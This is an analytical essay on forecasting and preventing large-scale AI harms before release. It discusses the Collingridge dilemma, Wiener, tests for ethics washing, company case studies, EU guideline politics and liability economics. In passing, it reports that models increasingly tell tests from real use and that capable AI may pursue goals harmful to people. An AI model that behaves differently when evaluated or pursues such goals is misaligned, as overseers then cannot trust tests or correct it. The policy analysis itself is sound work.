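# Anticipating Long-Term and Large-Scale Harms from Advanced AI Before Deployment

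## What anticipating harm before deployment involves

Anticipating a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) means forecasting it and acting to prevent it before the system that could cause it goes into use. With most new technologies, manufacturers have sold the product first, people have found out how it affects them, and governments have regulated it afterwards, often with decent results. Whether this approach will be adequate for the most capable AI systems is a practical question for companies deciding on a release, for the officials and auditors who check on them, and for researchers choosing what to work on.

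Advanced AI means general-purpose AI at or beyond the level of the strongest current systems, including future systems that exceed people at most tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which excludes, for example, a program that only reads X-rays.

In February 2026, an assessment that drew on more than a hundred experts reported that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also reported that AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a programmer about half an hour. Both findings were out of date within ten months, which gives some idea of how hard forecasting is. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often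 complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved theorems that had been open for decades. Their abilities remain uneven, and they still get easy questions about what is in a picture wrong.

Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether through public release, release to selected customers, or use inside the company that built it.

### Scale and duration

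A large-scale harm falls on very many people, or on institutions that whole societies depend on. A long-term effect lasts for decades or more, whether or not it begins soon.

Some harms could be sudden. For example, attackers could use an AI system to find a flaw in software that hospitals, banks and power companies all run, and services could fail for millions of people within a day. The ingredients for such an attack already exist. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist their operations. That falls short of shutting down a country's hospitals, so an attack on this scale is still a forecast.

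Harm can also build gradually. Suppose most businesses, newspapers and government departments come to rely on systems owned by a few firms. Each contract makes sense to the people who sign it. After twenty years, the firms can set terms that no government can refuse, and nobody can say exactly when they gained that power. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The cyberattack is an example of malicious use, while the slow concentration of power is closest to a systemic risk.

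The scale of a harm and its duration are separate properties. A continent-wide blackout that is fully repaired within a week is a large-scale harm with little long-term effect. A wrong automated diagnosis that leaves one patient disabled for fifty years has a long-term effect on a very small scale. The concentration of power would have both properties, and a large-scale cyberattack might too if it destroyed records that nobody could rebuild. "Long-term" refers to how long a harm lasts, and preventing such harm may still be urgent, because a change that lasts for generations may start with a contract somebody signs this year.

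### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and must be able to change the technology to avoid them, but that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

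The first half is an information problem and the second is a power problem. The power problem has several causes. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and businesses with an interest in a technology gather round it and obstruct later control. Collingridge also found, in case studies ranging from high-rise housing to the space shuttle, that some technologies are hard to correct because of how they are built. Genus and Stirling draw four warning signs from his work: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, so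 at least the last two signs are present.

Collingridge's everyday example was the car. In 1908, he argued, a government could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but could not have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or dependence on a fuel that runs out. British parliamentary debates from that July, recorded in the official report, Hansard (1908), closely fit his argument. On 13 July, the MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider requiring a sealed device on every car that would shut off the engine and apply the brake at the legal speed limit. John Burns, the minister responsible, declined. A Royal Commission had considered the idea and been put off by the engineering difficulties, the expense and the chance of tampering. When members raised the subject again a week later, Burns told them that, as an engineer, he knew how people could tamper with speed governors.

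Apart from speed, the car's critics worried mostly about dust. An officer of the Automobile Club, who had no reason to exaggerate the complaints, told the Royal Commission that dust was the chief cause of feeling against the car (Commercial Motor, *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*). A member for Kent also raised dust in Parliament as a danger to health and property (Hansard, 1906). Nobody in these exchanges mentioned exhaust fumes or the supply of oil. The proposed remedy, tarring the roads, was sensible, and it also helped adapt the country to the car. People in 1908 did foresee a harm, but not the one that mattered most.

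Cars now illustrate the other half of the dilemma. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union has had to carry a speed-limiting aid, under the rule set out in the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The requirement came 116 years after Cox's question and is weaker than what he wanted, because a warning alone satisfies it, drivers can override the aid, and cars already on the road are exempt. From 7 July 2026, new cars must also have emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) counts 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. Its *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) describes cities that inherited transport systems built largely around private vehicles. It also reports that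 the death rate fell by a fifth between 2011 and 2025 while more than a billion vehicles joined the roads. Late control can work, but it has taken a very long time, and many people have died in the meantime.

Early warning was evidently not enough to keep lead out of petrol. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the likely damage to health in 1925, when American companies were only beginning to market the fuel. The phase-out did not start until the 1970s.

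If Burns had agreed to Cox's device, he would have imposed an expensive and unreliable mechanism on every motorist. It was aimed at speed and dust and would have done nothing about lead. By refusing, he left the problem to successors who faced far more cars and far more people who depended on them. Either choice had real drawbacks, and he had to choose without knowing how large they were. Bengio and colleagues call the same bind for AI the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They add that testing before deployment has become a less reliable source of information, since models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. More than a billion people already use AI, which may make it harder to change course later.

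Collingridge thought that early prediction was unachievable but that control was still possible. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little expense, and to keep several technical options open so that no society comes to rely on just one.

Croy points out a gap in this advice. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908 nobody could have judged how much to spend on monitoring a kind of air pollution that nobody expected. Croy thinks prediction is a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was new too, but people could foresee its effects much better than those of the car in 1908, because they had eighty years of driving to go on. This seems right, and it makes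 anticipation less demanding, since a rough forecast may be enough to decide how much to spend on caution.

The record since 1980 is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds many cases of successful control. In some, a new technology did harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing pollutants that chemists could measure. In others, such as civil aviation, engineers built in so many layers of precaution that they could manage without fully knowing how the system might fail. The review places AI in a more difficult group with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where one name covers many unlike activities and a rule aimed at the whole field can easily miss the danger. Considering only the most capable general-purpose systems makes the category somewhat less vague, but people can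 still use those systems in many different ways.

### Wiener's argument from speed

Collingridge was thinking of societies, which take decades to notice a problem and decades more to fix it. Twenty years earlier, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) had described a similar problem that can arise within a single run of a machine. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course.

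Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces each side held. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would have matched the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that people may well be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but perhaps not before it finishes its task. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful, like a driver's reaction after the car has hit a wall.

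An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The argument requires only that the machine's work get ahead of the owner's information. The factory is not intelligent, and its failure unfolds over months rather than at electronic speed. Wiener says outright that machines need not surpass human intelligence for the danger to arise.

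If a machine acts too fast and too irreversibly for anyone to interrupt, its users need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in control of nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably destroy humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if their scoring differed from what the country actually valued, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win under that scoring but destroyed the country.

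Wiener argued from examples rather than measurements, so his paper doesn't estimate how often machines will act too fast for their users to control. His reasoning also gives people little reason to withhold an AI system if they can pause it and reverse what it has done. He wanted people to attempt foresight, but he wrote that a scientist works within a process in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, and that the foresight this requires is "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable".

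### Two objections and eight decisions

Opponents of early action have two main objections. One is that the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to foresee its harms well enough to act on them. The other is that work done before a dangerous system exists achieves nothing. Someone can hold either objection without the other. For example, a person may be quite sure that a harm is coming and still think that nothing done today will reduce it. Uncertainty matters most when people decide how far ahead to look, make forecasts and set a standard of evidence. When they choose what work to do, they have to answer the objection that early work is futile.

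For someone who has to do this work, or judge whether others have done it, the task breaks down into eight decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Establish whether an organisation's ethics work changes what it builds or releases. If it only signals good intentions, which critics call ethics washing, the later decisions will have no effect.
2. Choose, for each harm, between preventing it beforehand and responding afterwards. Much depends on whether anyone could undo it.
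3. Decide how far ahead to look. This settles which harms are on the list at all.
4. Forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and what harm could come of it.
5. Decide how much evidence to require before acting on a forecast. A demand for proof may use up the time in which action was cheap, while a very low standard lets any alarming story set policy.
6. Choose preventive work that can succeed in the time available.
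7. Set the conditions for release in advance, before anyone knows whether the system will meet them.
8. Decide whether and how to release a system whose harms are still uncertain. Use inside the company counts here, since harm can begin before the public has access.

People will sometimes have to revisit earlier decisions. For instance, if a new forecast puts a harm ten years sooner than previously expected, they will have to reconsider whether to prevent it or respond to it.

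## Telling ethics done for reputation from ethics aimed at large effects

Ethics work inside an AI company can fail to prevent a large-scale harm for two unrelated reasons. It may have no influence on what the company builds or releases. Or it may have plenty of influence, all of it spent on other problems. People often run the two together. They assume that a company whose leaders talk about human extinction must be taking the future seriously, or that a team working on something as concrete as biased hiring software must be getting results. Taken separately, the two questions give four combinations:

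| | Limited effects, felt now | Large-scale or long-term effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions change** | Reviewers hold back a hiring tool until it stops marking down women's applications. | A safety team blocks the release of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. |
| **Decisions stay the same** | A company publishes fairness principles and sells the hiring tool as it was. | A chief executive warns of human extinction, and the company keeps its existing release schedule. |

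The reviewers who fix the hiring tool are doing real ethics, and people who worry mainly about catastrophe have no grounds for calling it public relations. The chief executive has picked a much larger subject but changed nothing. A hiring tool's bias can also be a large-scale harm if the tool screens applicants for half the employers in a country, and a long-term one if it keeps a generation of women out of a profession. An assessor therefore has to ask how far the effects reach, and can't judge that from the topic alone.

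The division between AI ethics and AI safety adds to the confusion. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes AI ethics as dealing mostly with harms from present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy, and AI safety as dealing mostly with systems capable enough to compete with humanity for control. Either kind of work can be sincere or empty, so the same questions apply to an "ethics board" and a "safety team".

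### What counts as ethics washing

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. The term is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. Signalling includes advertising, as well as hiring well-known ethicists and publicising their work. A company that causes harm but has never signalled a commitment to ethics isn't ethics washing, although it may be behaving worse than one that is.

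This definition leaves out motives, which some other scholars include. Biddle and colleagues want a test that outsiders can apply, and outsiders can only observe behaviour. A well-meaning company can therefore be guilty of ethics washing, and a cynical company is not guilty if its ethics office stops bad products. That seems right if the aim is to prevent harm, since the harm comes from what a company releases, whatever its managers' motives.

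In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher who helped write the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Unlike the behavioural definition, this one depends on purpose. A company's ethics office might block dangerous products, and the company's lobbyists might cite this record to argue that no law is needed. Metzinger's definition counts this as ethics washing if they are promoting the ethics debate to prevent a law, but the behavioural definition does not, because the company is doing what it advertises.

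Safety-washing, like greenwashing, is a form of deception. It means misleading people into thinking that a system is safe, or that safety is a high priority for the company, when it isn't. It is harder to detect than greenwashing. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, but experts disagree about what would make an advanced AI system safe, so a company can choose the cheapest approach and follow it faithfully. A company can also use the word "safety" loosely. A team that stops a chatbot from insulting people is making AI safer in one sense, but a customer who hears that the company has a large safety team may imagine that it does something else. Critics can also misuse the term "safety-washing" by applying it to every approach except their own.

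Biddle and colleagues leave open how large the gap between words and conduct must be to count as ethics washing, but they suggest looking at both the size of the gap and the seriousness of its consequences. By that reasoning, a small exaggeration about tests for dangerous capabilities could count as ethics washing even if a similar exaggeration about office recycling would be ordinary boasting.

### Testing whether an ethics office has power

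One common form of ethics washing is the symbolic ethics office. Its members may be sincere, and their recommendations thoughtful, but nothing else in the organisation changes because of them. To tell such an office from a real one, Biddle and colleagues borrow a theory of power within organisations that David Hickson and four co-authors published in 1971. On this theory a department has power when other departments depend on it, which requires three things:

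- **It copes with uncertainty.** A company can't be sure how customers will use a model, how regulators will react or what the model will do to the people it affects. An ethics office copes with this uncertainty if it influences decisions about development and release.
- **It is hard to replace.** Its members need to know ethics, understand the technology well enough to notice which design choices have moral consequences, and get on with engineers who want to launch first. If the company can easily find those skills elsewhere, it can ignore the office.
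- **It is central.** Its work connects with that of other departments, and the company's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

All three come in degrees, and so does power. As a rough test, an ethics office is symbolic if the engineers would carry on as before after the company closed it. Some technology companies have closed their ethics offices, apparently without much disruption, and Biddle and colleagues treat this as evidence that those offices were never central.

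They also argue that an office with power must promote ethical values at least to some extent. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because a department can be indispensable for filling in the forms a regulator demands without ever changing a product. An assessor therefore needs evidence both that the office can disrupt the company and that it improves the company's decisions.

Biddle and colleagues expect a business to keep an office that can obstruct it only under pressure, which could come from customers and campaigners, from governments, or from people the company needs, such as major investors and scarce engineers. The European Union's AI Act, which requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on the market, is an example of government pressure. The promise that six AI companies made to the White House in 2026 to form internal safety teams is voluntary, so it is probably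 weaker. All of these pressures are hard to keep up, because campaigners run short of money, politicians may depend on technology firms for donations, and executives have financial interests of their own.

The assessment itself consists of questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator can put to a company, with a rule for interpreting the replies. In order, the steps are:

1. **Check that the office is genuine.** Ask which values it promotes and whether they are specific to this organisation. Find out whether it gives research teams actual requirements, for example by forbidding a source of data or a use of the product, and whether it justifies them by those values. Staff should also have a confidential way to report problems to it.
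2. **Check that it has power.** Ask which projects need its approval, whether it can refuse, and whether it ever has. Then find out whether other departments obey, and what would go wrong for the company if the office did not exist.
3. **Check its resources and who watches it.** Compare its budget and staff with those of the research teams. Ask what information it collects, who judges its performance, who can dismiss its members, and whether current and former employees may criticise the company freely.
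4. **Interpret the answers, including silence.** A company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer serious questions about it. Evidence of favourable answers in the first two steps is good reason to think the office is real. A link to a brochure, or no reply, is reason to suspect ethics washing, although later evidence may overturn the suspicion.

Biddle and colleagues suggest that, besides listening to the company's representatives, the investigator read internal documents, observe the organisation at work, and raise a concern to see how it responds. They offer no scoring system, so the assessment depends largely on judgement. The question about refusals is probably the most useful, because a documented refusal that cost the company money is hard to fake.

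The third step is needed because an office can have real power while the company is still ethics washing. The office may be too small for the organisation, so that it reviews a few products well and never sees the rest. It may be co-opted, so that it makes sure researchers get consent from their human subjects, for example, but uses the same authority to cover up misconduct elsewhere. Or the company may follow its rules only when convenient, skipping the review when a deadline is close. This last failure may be the most dangerous for advanced AI, because the deadline a company least wants to miss is likely to be the one for its most capable model.

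A referee objected that this is too demanding, because even an office that only puts up posters about social responsibility might prompt a researcher to think more carefully. Biddle and colleagues agree that it might, but they claim that such an office is symbolic, which makes ethics washing likely but doesn't prove it.

### Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply its published AI principles to hard cases. According to Biddle and colleagues, the members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days of criticism of its membership from inside and outside the company.

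The council clearly fails the test of centrality. No project needed its approval, so research would have gone on undisturbed without it. Its members may have had expertise that Google lacked, but an office needs all three properties. The council never had time to do anything, so this verdict rests entirely on its design, and an advisory body can sometimes gain more influence than its terms provide. The council's critics, who included Google staff, changed a company decision in little more than a week.

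DeepMind, a London AI company, had obtained a more ambitious promise. When Google bought it in January 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The public learned of the board from a leak. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the company had convened the board and that its purpose so far was to educate its members about the issues. A year later, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

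Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the ethics board. If so, the founders gave up money for the board, which is strong evidence that they were sincere but little evidence about whether the board worked. Two years after the sale, its members were still learning the subject. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional at Go, during that period, so it is hard to see how the company's work could have depended on them.

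The rule about silence applies here, because senior people at DeepMind had cited the board as one way the company was leading on ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, saying that a board meant for long-term issues should above all be done well, even if that took time. This is a fair reason for choosing members slowly, but it does little to justify refusing to name them.

Like Google's council, DeepMind's separate board for its health projects had unpaid members and planned four meetings a year. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman presented the lack of pay as a sign of independence. DeepMind named the members, left them free to speak publicly and expected them to issue an annual statement. So an assessor shouldn't make too much of unpaid members or infrequent meetings. An outside board with no veto can still have some influence if it can tell the public what it has found.

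OpenAI's Superalignment team was different again, because its members were researchers inside the company. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Computing power is among the scarcest resources in AI research, so this was a far more substantial promise than a seat on a council.

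In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to a fifth. The same people said that nobody had explained how to calculate the fifth or how much of it was due each year.

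The team's expertise was hard to replace, but OpenAI kept releasing products without it, so the team was not central. The test fits a research team imperfectly, though, because Superalignment existed to produce knowledge. It published research, including a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The definition of ethics washing gives a clearer result. OpenAI advertised a specific commitment and, if Fortune's sources were right, did not act on it, whatever its leaders intended in 2023. The company could reply that the pledge covered four years and that safety research continued elsewhere at OpenAI. But because it closed the team after ten months, nobody outside the company could check whether it ever provided the computing power.

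A pledge is easier to check if it states an amount and a date and names someone who will publish the figures. Even then, a company may rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Outsiders also need employees who are free to talk. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, which Biddle and colleagues cite, that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

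### Testing which effects a body may consider

An ethics office could pass every test of power by doing excellent work on explaining credit decisions, even if its charter forbade it to discuss anything else. Someone concerned with large-scale harm therefore also needs to check the office's scope: which effects it may consider, over what period, whether it may look at systems that nobody has built yet, and who can take a subject off its agenda.

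An ethics board should state the period it covers in years. Häggström recommends dropping the label "long-term" for the risks of very capable AI, because many forecasts for the arrival of such systems have shortened from decades to less than ten years. A board that excludes "long-term risks" may be excluding the risks of systems its own company expects to build before the board's members retire.

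Google gave facial recognition and fairness as examples of what its council would discuss, which suggests a focus on present systems. Bostrom understood DeepMind's board to be concerned with long-term issues, and OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on systems that did not yet exist, but neither group appears to have had much say over what its company released.

The European Union's ethics guidelines show how a subject can be dropped from an agenda. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published that December, included a section on longer-term concerns. It gave three examples: AI systems with conscious experience, systems that form moral judgements and act on them, and general AI that designs ever more powerful successors without supervision. The draft argued that such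 developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so it was worth spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them. It also warned that the group had not agreed on this section, and asked the public for comments.

The final version came out in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members about the changes for *No red lines*. Metzinger said that he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. Members from industry then successfully pressed the group to remove the phrase. He said the group removed the passage on long-term risks because the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave if it stayed.

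The published guidelines kept a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns, and moved the examples into a footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta therefore slightly overstate the change when they write that the section disappeared completely, apart from a hint in a footnote. Still, a company that wanted to follow the paragraph would have had little idea what to assess.

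Metzinger complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the substance on long-term risks in the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines "has been destroyed". Häggström (2019) quotes this passage with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the same article, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

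Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, gives a different account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She recalls that members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, she writes, but they disagreed about whether those risks included general AI and artificial moral agents. Members' views on these questions often did not depend on whether they came from industry, universities or campaign groups. All of them, including Metzinger, signed the final document, and nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion.

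Smuha had reason to defend a process she had coordinated, and Metzinger had lost the argument, but their accounts fit together fairly well. Metzinger blames industry for the loss of the red lines, but the two people he names in connection with long-term risks were academics, who may have thought the scenarios far-fetched. A body's scope can shrink because its members honestly disagree, even when nobody is trying to protect a reputation.

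The group's procedure probably contributed. The group had 23 members from companies and, by Metzinger's count, only four philosophers. Smuha points out that it adopted documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. But consensus also gives a determined minority a good chance of getting a subject removed, and speculative subjects are the easiest to give up when a deadline is near. An assessor should look at how a body settles disagreements as well as who sits on it.

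Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean a debate that takes the place of law. The guidelines did not replace regulation, though they may have delayed it somewhat. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared they would not finish the guidelines in time. This gave industry a few more months. But in June 2019, as Smuha notes, the same experts recommended considering binding rules for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives, and the European Union later passed the AI Act.

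### The charge that warnings of catastrophe are advertising

Some critics think the public should be most suspicious of the companies that talk about catastrophe. An executive who says that AI might end humanity is also saying that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. The warning also makes the speaker sound responsible and may distract from harms happening now. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that extreme positions, both hopeful and fearful, drive too much of the debate and weaken efforts to govern AI, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "ghost story" (quoted in Häggström).

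Critics can point to the companies' own conduct. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then kept racing to build more capable systems. Even Häggström, who believes the risk is real, says that they pay "at least lip service" to safety while behaving like people who want to go as fast as possible. If lip service is all they offer, they are ethics washing by the behavioural definition.

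The warning may be true even if the people who give it profit from it. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of fire, but fires are still a real danger. Häggström argues that the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. If it isn't, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere, but if it is, trying to silence the discussion is a serious mistake. He argues that people can build machines far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon, and that such machines may pursue goals harmful to people unless someone prevents it. He acknowledges that this is not proven. A critic who wants to reject the argument has to find fault with one of its steps, and none of them depends on how much the people who repeat it are paid.

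Motive matters when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. If an executive says that secret tests revealed an alarming ability, the company's interest in sounding powerful is a good reason to want independent confirmation. But marketing is a less convincing explanation when a company tells governments its product could kill everyone, because that invites regulation, which might cost the company more than the publicity is worth.

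It is better to judge executives who issue such warnings by what their companies have given up as a result. Many would say they have to stay ahead because their rivals are less careful. That may be true, but it would justify almost any behaviour, so it deserves little credit unless the company can also point to a delayed release, a lost contract or a large research budget spent on safety.

### How the tests can mislead an outsider

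An ethics office that has never refused anything may be powerless, or engineers may be dropping bad ideas early because they know the office would reject them. An office with a formal veto may look stronger than it is if managers avoid sending it anything controversial. Interviews with the engineers may distinguish these cases, but the office's charter alone will not.

Silence is also hard to interpret. A company that has found its model helpful for making weapons has good reason to keep the details private, but it could still disclose that its safety team blocked a release, and roughly why. Detailed answers can make a large company look more responsible than it is, because it can afford to hire people who write them well. A small firm may have no ethics office and still behave responsibly because most of its staff do, as Biddle and colleagues acknowledge.

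The scope test is easier to game than the test of power, because a company can easily add "catastrophic risk" to its charter. It can also be unfair to people with narrow jobs. A security team that looks only at the next release might prevent a cyberattack on hospitals across a continent, and researchers who stop today's models from deceiving their users may learn something that helps with far more capable ones. It makes more sense to apply the test to a whole company than to penalize each team for work it leaves to others.

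Any result also goes out of date. In the autumn of 2023, an outsider would have found that OpenAI's Superalignment team was well led, ambitious and had been promised ample resources. Its shortage of computing power became public the following May. An assessor who can make only two visits should probably make the second just after the company has had to choose between a safety commitment and a launch date.

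## Choosing between preventing harm beforehand and responding afterwards

An ethics office that can block a release must still decide which harms justify doing so. Responding afterwards, through recalls, compensation and better designs, is often cheaper than prevention because it avoids spending money to prevent harms that would never have occurred. It works badly when the harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it or withdraw the release causing it at an acceptable cost.

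Withdrawing a model may not undo the harm it has caused, and some releases can't be withdrawn. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that doesn't bring back anyone who died because of it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can never recall the copies, even if they have done little harm so far. A release can also become permanent because people come to depend on the model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

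### Harms that allow no second attempt

Bostrom makes the strictest case for acting beforehand in *Existential Risks* (2002). He classifies risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global but "endurable", because humanity could eventually rebuild. An existential risk is one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to handle epidemics, floods and industrial accidents by living through many of them. Bostrom argues that this approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is "unworkable" for existential risks.

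Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but he still counts it as a risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have. A cautious series of trials could not have settled the question, since nobody would have survived the first failure. He adds that people may not fear such disasters enough because they have never seen one. Markets will also tend to provide too little protection, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid.

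This reasoning is sound, but it covers a narrow class of harms. Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence in that class, and deciding whether a particular AI system belongs there requires forecasting. His argument does not justify years of testing for a hiring tool. A weaker version applies more widely. Governments would learn a great deal from a cyberattack that closed hospitals across a continent for a week, but they would still have good reason to spend money on preventing one.

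Software also leaves less time to respond. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that ChatGPT set a record by reaching 100 million users two months after launch. A badly designed car reaches the roads gradually because manufacturers have to build cars one at a time, whereas a software company can release the same flaw to every user on the same day.

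### When liability is enough

People who prefer to respond afterwards can point out that liability law already makes companies careful in advance, because companies expect to pay for the damage they do. The economist Steven Shavell sets out the reasoning in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Under strict liability the company pays for any harm it causes, so it chooses the spending that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is also the total cost to society. No official has to tell the company how careful to be, and a court only has to observe the harm.

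Courts more often use a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if its care fell below a standard. This can produce the same amount of care, but the court has to work out what the right amount was, which is difficult when experts disagree about what makes an advanced AI system safe. A company that meets the standard also pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it will do too much of the risky activity. Shavell shows that this problem grows with the expected harm. Under this rule, a developer that had passed all the customary tests would face no extra liability for releasing a model to a hundred million people instead of a thousand.

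In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation will work better. One is who knows more about the risk. If companies understand their products better than officials do, liability lets them use that knowledge, while a regulator may demand the wrong precautions. AI developers usually know their own systems best, which favours liability. Their advantage is smaller for effects that depend on how millions of people use the system.

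Relying on liability after an accident also depends on whether the company could pay for the damage. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets could spend $50 million on a safeguard that would cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguard is worth $2 billion to society, or forty times its price. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $20 million on average, and the developer will not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Richer companies can pay for larger accidents, but none could pay for the deaths of millions of people.

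Liability also deters companies less if they can expect to escape being sued. Victims may not know what harmed them, or may be unable to trace it to one model. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If only one harm in ten leads to a successful claim, they can award ten times the loss. But larger awards are more likely to exceed what the company can pay. Raising damages also does little about a gradual concentration of power, where it is hard to say who would sue, or for what.

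Shavell's remaining consideration is administrative cost. Regulators have to inspect companies whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts act only after harm occurs. Even so, Shavell cites estimates that liability's legal and other expenses average a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation. Large-scale harm from AI resembles the second group, mainly because the developer would be unable to pay for it. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better for society, because regulators lack full information and liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm. For example, a regulator might require tests for abilities that could cause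 a catastrophe and leave ordinary defects to the courts.

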